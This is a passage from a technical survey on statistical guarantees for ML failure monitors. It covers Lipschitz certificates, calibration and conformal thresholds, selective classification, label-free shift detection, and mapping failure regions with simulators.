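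Their algorithm divides the input space into cells with sides of length r and computes the share of failures among the samples in each cell. It gives every input in a cell the same interval around this share. The interval allows for sampling error and for the variation of η within the cell, for which the algorithm adds rλ√2 on each side. With Euclidean distance, this addition is large enough only for inputs with one or two dimensions, because the diagonal of a d-dimensional cell has length r√d.

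Suppose there are two inputs, λ is 1, and the engineer wants to know η to within 0.1 everywhere with 95% confidence. With the maximum norm and cells 0.05 wide, η varies by at most 0.05 within a cell. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then requires about 1,900 samples in each of the 400 cells, or about 770,000 in total. With six inputs, the total is about 280 billion. The algorithm's formula is cruder and requires about 590 million samples for the same sampling error with two inputs.

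Each interval uses only the samples from its own cell, so the engineer can choose a region that matters to her, such as low sun with a pedestrian nearby, and collect data and justify the Lipschitz assumption only for that region. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add that, with better-adapted cells, the sample count depends on the number of independent ways in which the data vary. If street images varied in only six such ways, the count would depend on six dimensions instead of a million pixels.

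They also give guarantees for regions without assuming smoothness, if a known class contains a classifier with a low error rate. The basic bound is the overall error bound divided by the region's share of inputs, so an overall bound of 0.1% becomes 10% in a region with 1% of the images. The bound can be tighter if all nearly optimal classifiers in the class agree throughout the region, which the engineer can check on unlabelled images.

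### Building a Lipschitz failure predictor

A neural network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Common activation functions, applied between these layers, don't increase distances, so if no matrix stretches any vector, the network's constant is at most 1.

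The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. An engineer can add a penalty to the loss, but this only brings the matrices close to the limit. She can compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always keeps it within the limit. Or she can use a training algorithm that keeps the matrices orthogonal, which means they preserve lengths.

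Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when its score F(x) is positive. If F has Lipschitz constant L, no change to the input smaller than |F(x)|/L can switch the alarm on or off. This holds for accidental changes and for adversarial ones, which an attacker designs to mislead the network. Computing this bound requires no search for possible attacks, since the monitor already computes F(x).

Brau and colleagues compare two image classifiers on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. In an ordinary network, the winning class led by 10.2 points, but a change of about 0.07 in Euclidean distance could erase the lead. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius equals changing every colour value by about one of 255 brightness steps. Glare changes an image far more than that, so the certificate doesn't cover the change from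 a clear image to one with low sun.

The certificate also doesn't show that the alarm is correct. As Brau and colleagues put it, a prediction can be stable without being correct, and a confidently wrong model remains wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so no attack can change its output, but it misses every failure.

Underestimating the constant is a problem here too, because it makes the certified radius too large. A common way to compute a matrix's largest stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues describe an attack that exploited flaws in one certification program. The program then certified 98.42% of a set of test images at a radius within which researchers found adversarial examples. Standard attention layers in transformers, the networks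 behind language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to the tutorial, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks, an older design for images.

### Why the constraint needs a margin

Limiting the Lipschitz constant rules out almost no decision boundaries. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same answers. They also trained a network with this constraint to 99.96% accuracy on images with random labels. A constrained network can therefore memorise noise as an ordinary one can, and the constraint alone doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

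The number falls only if the predictor must also score at least γ on failures and at most −γ on successes. A failure and a success must then be at least 2γ/L apart, which limits how many inputs can receive every possible combination of labels. If L/2γ is a whole number, at most (1 + L/2γ)^d inputs fit at that spacing in the unit cube with the maximum norm. For L/2γ = 10, this is 121 inputs in two dimensions and about 1.8 million in six. The limit plays the role of the VC dimension and doesn't depend on the size of the network, so Béthune and colleagues can prove that such classifiers are learnable at any size. But it grows with the number of dimensions almost exactly as the covering count does, so it is also too large to be useful for images.

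Failures and successes may also lack the required margin even when the original classes have it. Suppose every image with a pedestrian is very different from every image without one, but the base model's decision boundary runs through the images with pedestrians. The model is wrong on one side of this boundary and right on the other, so failures and successes can be arbitrarily similar. No Lipschitz failure predictor can have a margin there, and the engineer has to count inputs near the boundary as possible errors.

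Training for a large margin usually lowers accuracy. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) reported that the best methods of the time correctly classified and certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly. Leino proves that a Lipschitz certificate can in principle give the exact distance to any decision boundary, but the common networks made of flat pieces need extra capacity to achieve this. Near a corner where ten flat pieces meet at right angles, a simple network of this kind can leave more than 99% of a small cube uncertified, even though the points in it are safe from attack. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For a failure predictor, doubling the data could require finding twice as many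 rare failures.

### Attacks on the monitor's inputs

A threshold chosen on clean data can lose its guarantee when an attacker changes the inputs. If the score has Lipschitz constant L and the attacker can change the input by at most ε, a failure's score falls by at most Lε. Lowering the threshold by Lε restores the bound on the miss rate. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. The method worked on datasets as large as ImageNet and added almost no computation.

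In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold that misses 5% of failures has a false-alarm rate of 36%. If an attacker can lower scores by half a standard deviation, the miss rate rises to as much as 12.6%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount brings that maximum back to 5%, but the false-alarm rate on unaltered successes rises to 56%.

The engineer can also keep the threshold and calculate how much protection remains. Massena and colleagues derive bounds that hold for all attack sizes at once, using labelled data separate from the calibration set. They found that an earlier guarantee of this kind was wrong because of a subtle error similar to overfitting.

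None of this helps if an attacker can replace a sensor reading with any value. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies monitors that hand control to a verified backup when the system approaches an unsafe state. If the attacker controls q measurements and there is no noise, the safety guarantee holds only if removing any 2q measurements leaves enough to determine whether the system is safe. For example, if at most one of three distance sensors is corrupted, at least two will agree, and their shared reading is the true distance. If there are only two sensors and they read 5 and 50 metres, either reading could be correct.

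Below this level of redundancy, the guarantee fails abruptly. The attacker can make a safe run and an unsafe run produce identical readings, so any monitor that relies on those readings must either interrupt the safe run or miss the unsafe one. More training data can't help the monitor tell the two runs apart. A monitor can stay safe by intervening whenever any state consistent with the readings is dangerous, but the attacker can then trigger needless interventions. If the sensors the attacker can't reach are sufficient on their own, the monitor can tolerate corruption of all the others.

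## Guarantees from calibration data

An engineer who can't justify a Lipschitz constant, or doesn't know how a supplier trained the failure predictor, can still measure the predictor's accuracy. She freezes it, runs it on fresh labelled examples and counts the errors. Because nobody used these examples for training, the count behaves like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, and a standard formula turns it into a bound on the true error rate. The formula is the same for a single threshold and for a network with a billion weights. It assumes only that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

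### Counting errors in groups of inputs

Barber's theorem rules out narrow intervals for single inputs, but not for groups of them. Sammut's partition algorithm divides the inputs into a finite number of cells and gives each cell one interval. If a cell contains N calibration examples and the base model is wrong on a share η̂ of them, the interval is

η̂ ± √(ln(2/α) / (2N)),

cut off at 0 and 1. An empty cell gets the whole range from 0 to 1. For any given cell, the interval contains the true error rate with probability at least 1 − α over calibration sets.

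Suppose a cell contains 200 images and the base model is wrong on 20 of them. With α = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69/400), or about 0.096, so the interval runs from 0.4% to 19.6%. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, an error rate near one half. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval for the same counts runs from 6.2% to 15.0%.

Finer cells have wider intervals. With 10,000 calibration images spread evenly over the cells, the Hoeffding margins are:

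| Number of cells | Images per cell | Margin at 95% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 200 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 20 | 30.4 |

Sammut's guarantee applies to each cell separately, so among 50 cells two or three of the 95% intervals may be wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, give a guarantee for all cells at once. They sort inputs into K bins by the base model's confidence and compute an exact binomial interval for each bin with an error probability of δ/K, so the probability that any interval is wrong is at most δ. With 50 cells, the interval for the cell with 20 errors widens to about 4% to 19%.

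Park and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 20 bins, 20,000 calibration images and a δ of 1%. All 20 intervals contained the accuracy measured on 10,000 other images. They also built a classifier that uses a fast network when that network is confident and a slow one otherwise, and allowed its error rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the slow network's 22.3%. When they chose the confidence threshold from observed accuracies alone, the error rate was 24.5%, above the 24.3% limit. When they used the intervals, it was 23.3%, and the combined classifier needed 32% less computation than the slow network.

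The engineer has to fix the cells before looking at the calibration labels. Sammut forms them by clustering the base model's output probabilities on a separate dataset, with the probabilities sorted by size so that the predicted class makes no difference. For an ImageNet classifier that was wrong on about 20% of images, one cell's error-rate interval ran from 38.8% to 84.6% and another's from 0 to 1.3%. If these are 95% intervals, the formula implies about 35 calibration images in the first cell and at least 10,900 in the second.

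Sammut raises an alarm in every cell whose interval reaches the threshold τ, so a cell with a true error rate of τ or more gets an alarm with probability at least 1 − α. Cells with little data also get alarms, whatever their true error rate. When τ and α are both 5%, a cell with no observed errors needs 738 examples to avoid an alarm, or 72 with the exact interval.

This guarantee doesn't bound the miss rate. Suppose 90% of images lie in cells with an error rate of 1% and the rest in cells with an error rate of 30%. Raising alarms only in the second group misses 23% of all failures, because the first group is so much larger.

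Sammut compared the method with three heuristic scores that have no guarantee:

| Data and base model | AUROC of Sammut's method | AUROC of the heuristic scores |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.910 | 0.916 to 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.932 | 0.902 to 0.936 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny | 0.846 | 0.803 to 0.867 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 0.864 | 0.829 to 0.877 |

The method with the guarantee has an AUROC at most about 2 percentage points below that of the best heuristic score. Some loss is expected because all images in a cell get the same score, so the method can't rank them against each other.

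### Choosing which inputs to accept

An engineer may need a particular error rate rather than an estimate for each cell. She can let the base model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold to meet her target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method for doing this with a trained network:

1. Sort the m calibration examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
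2. Count the accepted examples, k, and the errors among them, e. Compute an upper bound b on the error rate of accepted inputs.
3. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat this ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, halving the range each time.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(k, j) b^j (1 − b)^(k−j) = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉, with the sum running from j = 0 to e.

This is the same binomial sum as in the rule of Tong and colleagues, solved for the error rate. The intended guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the error rate among accepted inputs is at most b.

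With a target of 1%, a δ of 0.1% and about 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, the method accepted 78.6% of test images, and the base model was wrong on 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv also counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. By this measure, with a target of 2%, the method accepted 59% of test images for the better of their two networks, which was wrong on 1.9% of those.

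The paper reports lower bounds than its formula gives. In the CIFAR-10 example, the method accepted about 3,911 calibration images, with 31 errors. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts, but the paper's table lists 0.99%. For the ImageNet example, the formula gives about 2.3%, but the paper reports 2%.

Their proof also treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search uses the labels to decide which threshold to try next. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing δ by the total number of candidate thresholds. The same correction would raise the CIFAR-10 bound to about 1.8%.

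Many practitioners leave out the bound and pick a threshold at which the observed error rate meets the limit. Zhou and Wang simulated this with 200 calibration examples and a limit of 5%. Depending on the base model's failure rate, 49% to 73% of the thresholds chosen this way had error rates above the limit on new data, compared with none of those chosen with an exact binomial bound.

The choice of bound matters most for small calibration sets. With 200 examples, a limit of 10% and a δ of 10%, the exact bound can certify a threshold that accepts at least 73 examples without an error. Hoeffding's inequality would need 380, more than the whole calibration set. When the base model failed on 10% of inputs, the exact bound allowed 54.5% of all inputs to be accepted on average, while Hoeffding's inequality allowed none.

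### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction needs fewer examples but gives only an average guarantee. Suppose the engineer has n successes that she didn't use for training. She computes a failure score for each and sets the threshold at the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th lowest score. With 99 successes and an α of 5%, this is the 95th lowest. If a new success is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

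Engineers usually calibrate on successes because they are easy to collect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), for instance, develops robot monitors that need no failure data. But calibrating on successes bounds only the rate of false alarms, so a score made of random numbers would also meet a 5% limit on false alarms while missing 95% of failures.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate on dangerous situations instead, which bounds the miss rate. With n recorded failures and a target miss rate of ε, the threshold is the ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋-th lowest failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm for any score at or above it. A new failure scores below the threshold with probability at most ε. For a target of 5%, 19 failures are enough, while a high-probability guarantee needs 59.

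With 19 failures, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The true miss rate then averages 5%, but it exceeds 5% for 38% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% for 14%. To rule out such higher rates, an engineer has to compute a confidence interval for a binomial proportion. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) examines this connection.

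Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee is adequate for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one such danger. They concede that it may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because missed alarms can be correlated. For example, all the cars share a threshold, so if it is too high, the whole fleet misses too many dangers. But on two driving datasets, they found little correlation between missed alarms. They also found that a worse score led to more false alarms but not to more misses.

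Conformal methods can also be used to decide when a base model should answer. For each input, they return a set of labels that contains the correct one with probability 1 − ε. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) accept an answer only if the set contains exactly one label. The error rate among accepted answers can be much higher than ε. With two classes, a set that contains both labels is never wrong, so all the errors fall on the other inputs. If ε is 5% and 40% of sets contain one label while the rest contain both, up to 12.5% of accepted answers can be wrong.

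### Limiting misses and false alarms together

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Their method can limit several error rates at once. For a failure predictor, it works as follows:

1. Choose N candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, and set a limit for the miss rate and another for the false-alarm rate.
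2. For each threshold, count the misses and false alarms. For each count, compute the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at its limit.
3. Keep the threshold if both probabilities are at most δ/N.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every threshold the method keeps meets both limits. The engineer can therefore choose any of them, even by comparing their results on the same calibration data.

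Take the earlier example of normally distributed scores, with means of 2 for failures and 0 for successes. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes, tests five thresholds with a δ of 5%, and wants both error rates to be at most 20%. A threshold passes if it produces at most 170 misses and at most 170 false alarms. Typical counts would be:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Result |
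|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115 | 212 | Rejected |
| 0.9 | 136 | 184 | Rejected |
| 1.0 | 159 | 159 | Kept |
| 1.1 | 184 | 136 | Rejected |
| 1.2 | 212 | 115 | Rejected |

The thresholds 0.9 and 1.1 also meet the limits, since the higher of their error rates is 18.4%, but 1,000 examples are too few to prove it.

If the engineer lowers both limits to 10%, no threshold can meet them. At 1.0 both error rates are 15.9%, and moving the threshold lowers one but raises the other. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method then returns no threshold, and she needs a better predictor or looser limits. If suitable thresholds exist, an empty result means the calibration set is too small to confirm them.

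Dividing δ by N makes each test harder to pass as the number of candidates grows. If the engineer can order the candidates from most to least promising without using the calibration data, she can test each at the full δ and stop at the first one that doesn't pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this made the tests much more powerful.

They also used the method on CIFAR-10 to limit two error rates of a system that rejects unfamiliar images and returns a set of labels for the rest. The system could reject at most 5% of familiar images and omit the correct label from at most 1% of its sets. With 8,000 calibration images and a δ of 10%, it exceeded a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, which is the permitted share. It also rejected more than 99% of images from ImageNet, although the guarantee doesn't cover those.

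### Useless scores and hidden errors

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that risk control of this kind holds no matter how poor the original model is. A valid bound is therefore no evidence that a failure predictor can recognise failures. If an engineer assigned images to cells at random, every cell would have roughly the same error rate as the whole dataset. Sammut's intervals would be correct, but they wouldn't help the engineer decide when to raise an alarm.

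When the error rate among accepted inputs must stay below a limit, a system with a weak score refuses almost every input. Zhou and Wang tested detectors that use sound to find machine faults. The detectors ranked faulty sounds above normal ones only slightly more often than chance, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65. For error limits of up to 20%, the thresholds with a valid bound accepted almost no recordings.

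A cell's average error rate, like the overall average, can hide a group with a much higher rate. Suppose 20 of the 200 images in the earlier cell show low sun, and the base model is wrong on 16 of these but on only 4 of the other 180. The interval of 0.4% to 19.6% is correct for the whole cell, but the model is wrong on 80% of the low-sun images.

Zhou and Wang found such differences in a detector of AI-generated images. They chose a threshold certified to let the detector accept at most 20% of fakes as real. It accepted 0 to 2% of the fakes from two of the image generators but 23% to 30% of those from two others.

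### When the data change

A bound can fail in a new city because the mix of images within a cell can change. If low sun appears in half of the same cell's images there instead of a tenth, the error rate rises from 10% to 41%, far above the interval, even though the base model is no worse on images with or without low sun.

Zhou and Wang measured how often this breaks a guarantee. They simulated six groups of inputs with different failure rates and score distributions, and chose thresholds with the exact bound and a δ of 10%. When calibration and test data contained all six groups, at most 1% of the thresholds exceeded their limit. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, 11% of the thresholds exceeded a limit of 5%, 27% exceeded a limit of 10% and 30% exceeded a limit of 20%.

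In the experiments with machine sounds, nearly all violations came from one type of machine, valves. For one detector, with a limit of 40%, the threshold failed in 63% of the trials in which valves appeared only in the test data, and in none of the others. In the simulation, using the strictest threshold that any calibration group required reduced violations to between 0 and 7%. But at a limit of 10%, this lowered the acceptance rate from 62% to 2%, and it still gives no guarantee for a group missing from the calibration data.

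Reweighting can correct for a change in the mixture. The engineer multiplies each calibration example by the ratio of its frequency in the new data to its frequency in the old. In the example, each low-sun image gets a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of about 0.56, which gives the correct error rate of 41%. This requires three things:

- The error probability η(x) must be the same in both places. Weights can't correct for a new camera that makes the model fail on scenes it used to handle.
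- The calibration data must include every kind of input that appears in the new data. No weight can make up for a complete absence of fog.
- The engineer must know the ratios or estimate them well. She can do this from unlabelled images, but errors in the ratios affect the bound.

Unequal weights also make the data less informative. In the example, the 200 weighted images give about as much information as 72 unweighted ones, so the margin is wider.

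### Detecting deterioration without labels

An engineer will reweight the data only if she knows they have changed. She could find out by regularly labelling new images and counting the errors, but labels are often expensive or arrive late. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that checks unlabelled inputs for signs that the model's performance has deteriorated. Like Rejectron, D3M relies on disagreement between classifiers that all do well on the original data. These classifiers mostly agree on familiar inputs but can differ on unfamiliar ones, where the training data may not determine the answer.

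D3M has three steps:

1. Train the base model with a final layer that gives a probability distribution over its outputs. Sampling from this distribution produces many slightly different sets of predictions.
2. Draw a batch of familiar inputs that the model didn't train on, sample several sets of predictions, and record the highest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the base model. Repeat this for many batches.
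3. Compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is higher than in all but a share α of the familiar batches.

An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. If the data haven't changed, about a fraction α of batches will still trigger a false alarm. With an α of 10% and one batch a day, that is about three false alarms a month.

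Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised two-class version of the method, which searches all rival classifiers with an error rate of at most a small ε on the original data. They assume that each input's correct label stays the same. If the base model's error rate is also at most ε, no rival can disagree with it on more than 2ε of the original data. With a large enough batch, the method will therefore detect any change that raises the highest disagreement rate above 2ε.

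The method can fail if the base model is inaccurate. Rival models may then disagree with it so often on familiar data that their disagreement on new data isn't noticeably higher. In that case, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however large the batch is.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that the base model has deteriorated, because the rival may be the one that is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues state a condition meant to rule this out, but no real change can meet it. The condition requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and a change within that limit can raise the rate by at most κ. Their theory therefore shows that deterioration leads to disagreement, but not that disagreement implies deterioration.

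D3M was tested on three datasets on which the base model was known to do worse, and compared with Detectron, an earlier method that needs the original training data and has to retrain classifiers during operation. The table gives the average share of deteriorated batches that each method detected, with an α of 10%.

| New data | D3M, batches of 10 | D3M, batches of 50 | Detectron, batches of 50 |
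|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs similar to CIFAR-10 | 40% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 96% |

D3M's results varied considerably between training runs. For heart patients and batches of 50, the standard deviation of the detection rate was 33 percentage points, so an engineer who trains a single model could get a monitor that is much worse than average.

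Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018, its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained it on adults aged 18 to 52, it did worse as they added older patients to the test data, and D3M detected the larger drops. D3M doesn't estimate the new error rate, so after an alarm the hospital would still have to label recent cases to compute new bounds.

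## Mapping failure regions in simulation

An engineer with a simulator can label any input by running the simulator on it, and can choose each new input based on earlier results. Simulated failures are usually deterministic, so Barber's theorem doesn't rule out a precise map of the failure region. Several methods are designed to produce such a map without a known Lipschitz constant.

### Dividing the input space with Gaussian processes

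*Part-X* requires a simulator that returns a safety margin for each run. The inputs form a box with one side per input. The algorithm starts with the whole box as a single region:

1. Run the simulator at a few points spread over the region, then at points where a low margin seems likely.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the margins in the region.
3. Label the region "satisfying" if the model's whole range of uncertainty is above zero at all the points checked, or "violating" if it is below zero at all of them.
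4. Cut any other region in two along a randomly chosen input, and repeat.

Labelled regions still receive some runs, mostly where the model predicts a higher probability of failure, and they lose their label if the new results contradict it. Regions too small to cut again remain undecided. Because each region has its own Gaussian process, the margin may jump from one region to the next.

The first tests used three mathematical functions of two inputs, with 5,000 evaluations per map. The table compares the estimated failure areas with those from 150,000 random evaluations.

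| Function | Total area | Failure area, Gaussian processes | Failure area, random evaluations | Violating and undecided regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 1.628 | 1.626 | 1.901 |
| Goldstein-Price | 4 | 0.304 | 0.302 | 1.176 |
| Himmelblau | 100 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 31.95 |

An engineer who avoided every region not labelled satisfying would exclude an area almost four times as large as the true failure area of the Goldstein-Price function. For the Himmelblau function, the two estimates differ by more than six times the sampling error of the random estimate, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The reported standard error of the Gaussian-process estimate is below 0.0001, but this measures only how closely repeated maps agree.

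A more realistic test used a simulated F-16 with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The three inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. At a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, the failure region filled about 5.3% of the box on the maps, and random runs gave nearly the same figure. At 2,338.2 feet, where failures were much rarer, 23 of 50 searches with *Part-X* found at least one failure, compared with 6 of 50 random searches of the same length.

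The volume estimates were less reliable for such small regions. At 2,338.4 feet, the failure volume estimated from the maps averaged 0.026% of the box. None of 250,000 random runs failed, so the true volume is at most about 0.0012%, with 95% confidence. The interval reported for the maps includes zero, so it is consistent with this limit, but the estimate itself is more than 20 times the limit.

### What the bound owes to the model

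For a labelled region with n runs, *Part-X* limits the probability of excessive misclassification to

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n,

where α is a chosen error probability and p is the probability of failure according to the region's Gaussian process. In the simplest case, the guarantee for the whole map is the product of 1 − δ over all labelled regions. Take α = 5% and the most favourable value of p, which is 1. Ten regions with 500 runs each then give a guarantee that holds with a probability of at least 72%. For 50 regions with 100 runs each, the figure falls below 0.1%. A detailed map of a curved boundary needs many small regions, so its guarantee is practically empty at this budget.

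The bound also depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions. The proof treats the parameters that control the model's smoothness as known, although an engineer normally has to estimate them from the same runs. If a narrow strip of failures lies between the sampled points, an overly smooth model assigns almost no probability to failure there, and the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake. The formula for δ comes from a theorem about random samples, whereas the algorithm chooses its samples to find low margins. The main theorems assume that the misclassified volume is small, and the argument for dropping this assumption uses results proved under it.

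The engineer can check a finished map without relying on the model. If she runs 299 fresh random inputs from the satisfying regions and none fails, she can be 95% confident that at most 1% of those regions' volume fails.

### Learning readable rules

A map of thousands of small boxes is hard to interpret. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) instead learned short rules for when a system fails. They wanted to recognise spurious failures, which occur because the test input is unreasonable, such as a command for an aircraft to climb with its nose pointing down.

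One run of their slowest system took about four and a half minutes, so they compared strategies for using a fixed time budget. Each strategy spent half the budget on random inputs and artificial ones generated by SMOTE. They ran the system on every artificial input to see whether it failed, so SMOTE created no false labels here.

The surrogate-assisted strategy then trains a fast regression model to predict the safety margin. If the model predicts a margin of 8 and its average error is 2, the strategy records a pass without running the system. If the prediction is −1, the true margin could easily be positive, so the strategy runs the system and retrains the model. Jodat and colleagues trained seven kinds of surrogate model and always used whichever had the lowest error at the time. Two learning-guided strategies choose inputs near the estimated boundary between passes and failures and run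 the system on all of them. One estimates this boundary with a regression tree and the other with logistic regression.

A rule learner turns the results into a failure predictor. Jodat and colleagues tested the strategies on 16 requirements from six systems. Five systems came from a Lockheed Martin benchmark, and the sixth was a program with eight inputs that shares out network traffic. The averages on random test inputs were:

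| Strategy | Alarm precision | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-assisted | 72% | 88% |
| Regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random | 57% | 83% |

The surrogate-assisted rules were right on 83% of inputs. Wrong labels from the surrogate model probably explain little of the remaining error, since they made up only 1.4% of the data in a separate comparison on the 12 faster requirements.

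One rule for the network program predicts poor quality when the combined traffic in three classes exceeds 75% of its maximum. An expert with more than 25 years of experience said he could not have formulated this rule from his existing tests. The rule led to an inspection of the source code, which confirmed that these three classes take priority over the others. The expert approved all seven rules for this program. For the autopilot, a check against an aircraft handbook confirmed that 47 of 56 rules described spurious failures, while the other nine could also have pointed to real faults.

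None of these rules has a statistical guarantee. A surrogate with a small average error can still be very wrong on a particular input. The rules shown to the expert had no exceptions in the data, but the learner chose them to fit that data, so new runs could still reveal exceptions. The results also don't cover very rare failures well, because Jodat and colleagues left out six benchmark systems whose requirements either never failed or always failed.

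### Boxes with a statistical certificate

Testing each rule on fresh inputs would supply the missing guarantee. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, do this for neural networks. Their method, RF-ProVe, describes the set of inputs on which a network has a given output property, for example that a controller chooses a particular action. If the property marks a failure, this set is the failure region. Finding it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. RF-ProVe approximates it in four steps:

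1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and record whether the network has the property on each.
2. Train many shallow decision trees on these examples. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box of inputs.
3. Take every box whose examples all have the property, draw n new inputs from it, and accept the box if they all have the property too.
4. Stop when the accepted boxes cover the desired share of the set, as estimated from another random sample.

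To guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ that at least a share R of a box has the property, the method needs n = ln δ / ln R new inputs. The same calculation gave 59 failures for a miss rate of 5%. With δ = 0.1% and R = 99.5%, n is 1,379, regardless of the network's structure or number of input variables.

The certificate for the whole map needs some corrections. δ applies to each box, so with 1,000 candidate boxes the engineer should divide it by 1,000, which raises n to 2,757. The algorithm also accepts a box without new tests if it already contains n training examples, but the tree chose the box because those examples agreed, so she should run new tests on these boxes too. The boxes may also overlap. If their volumes add up to three times the volume they cover together, up to 1.5% of the map could be wrong instead of 0.5%.

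Marzari and colleagues also prove a bound on coverage, the share of the target set that the accepted boxes contain. They assume that the set consists of separate boxes, each at least k grid cells wide in every direction, with k at least 3. For N inputs, the guaranteed coverage is (1 − 2/k)^N, and the number of training examples must exceed n × k^N. With n = 1,379 and k = 10, the bound guarantees 64% coverage for two inputs and requires about 138,000 examples. For ten inputs, it guarantees 11% and requires about 14 trillion. With 20,000 examples and the same n, the theorem cannot apply to any network with three or more inputs, even for k = 3. The coverage figures in the experiments therefore come from counting random samples.

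The table gives results for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and for Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task. PREMAP is an earlier method that proves each region correct.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
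| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The new tests in step 3 account for much of the accuracy. Without them, 3.4% of the mapped inputs for Dubinsrejoin were wrong.

The control tasks had fewer than 15 inputs. On synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, coverage stayed above 75% and error below 5%, still using 20,000 training examples. A region that so few examples can outline in 30 dimensions must have a simple shape, so an intricate failure region could be much harder to map.

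If a map covers 90% of the failure region, an engineer who relies on it will treat the missing tenth as safe. She can avoid this by mapping the safe inputs instead. Any safe inputs the map misses will then only make her more cautious, and the certificate limits how much of the mapped volume can fail.

### Why an ε-net does not depend on the number of inputs

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) study how often an image classifier is confident in an answer that slightly altering the image would change. They avoid the problem of dimension by measuring this frequency without locating the failures. For each sampled image, they record the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest image found with a different answer. Each image then becomes a point in a plane, however many pixels it has.

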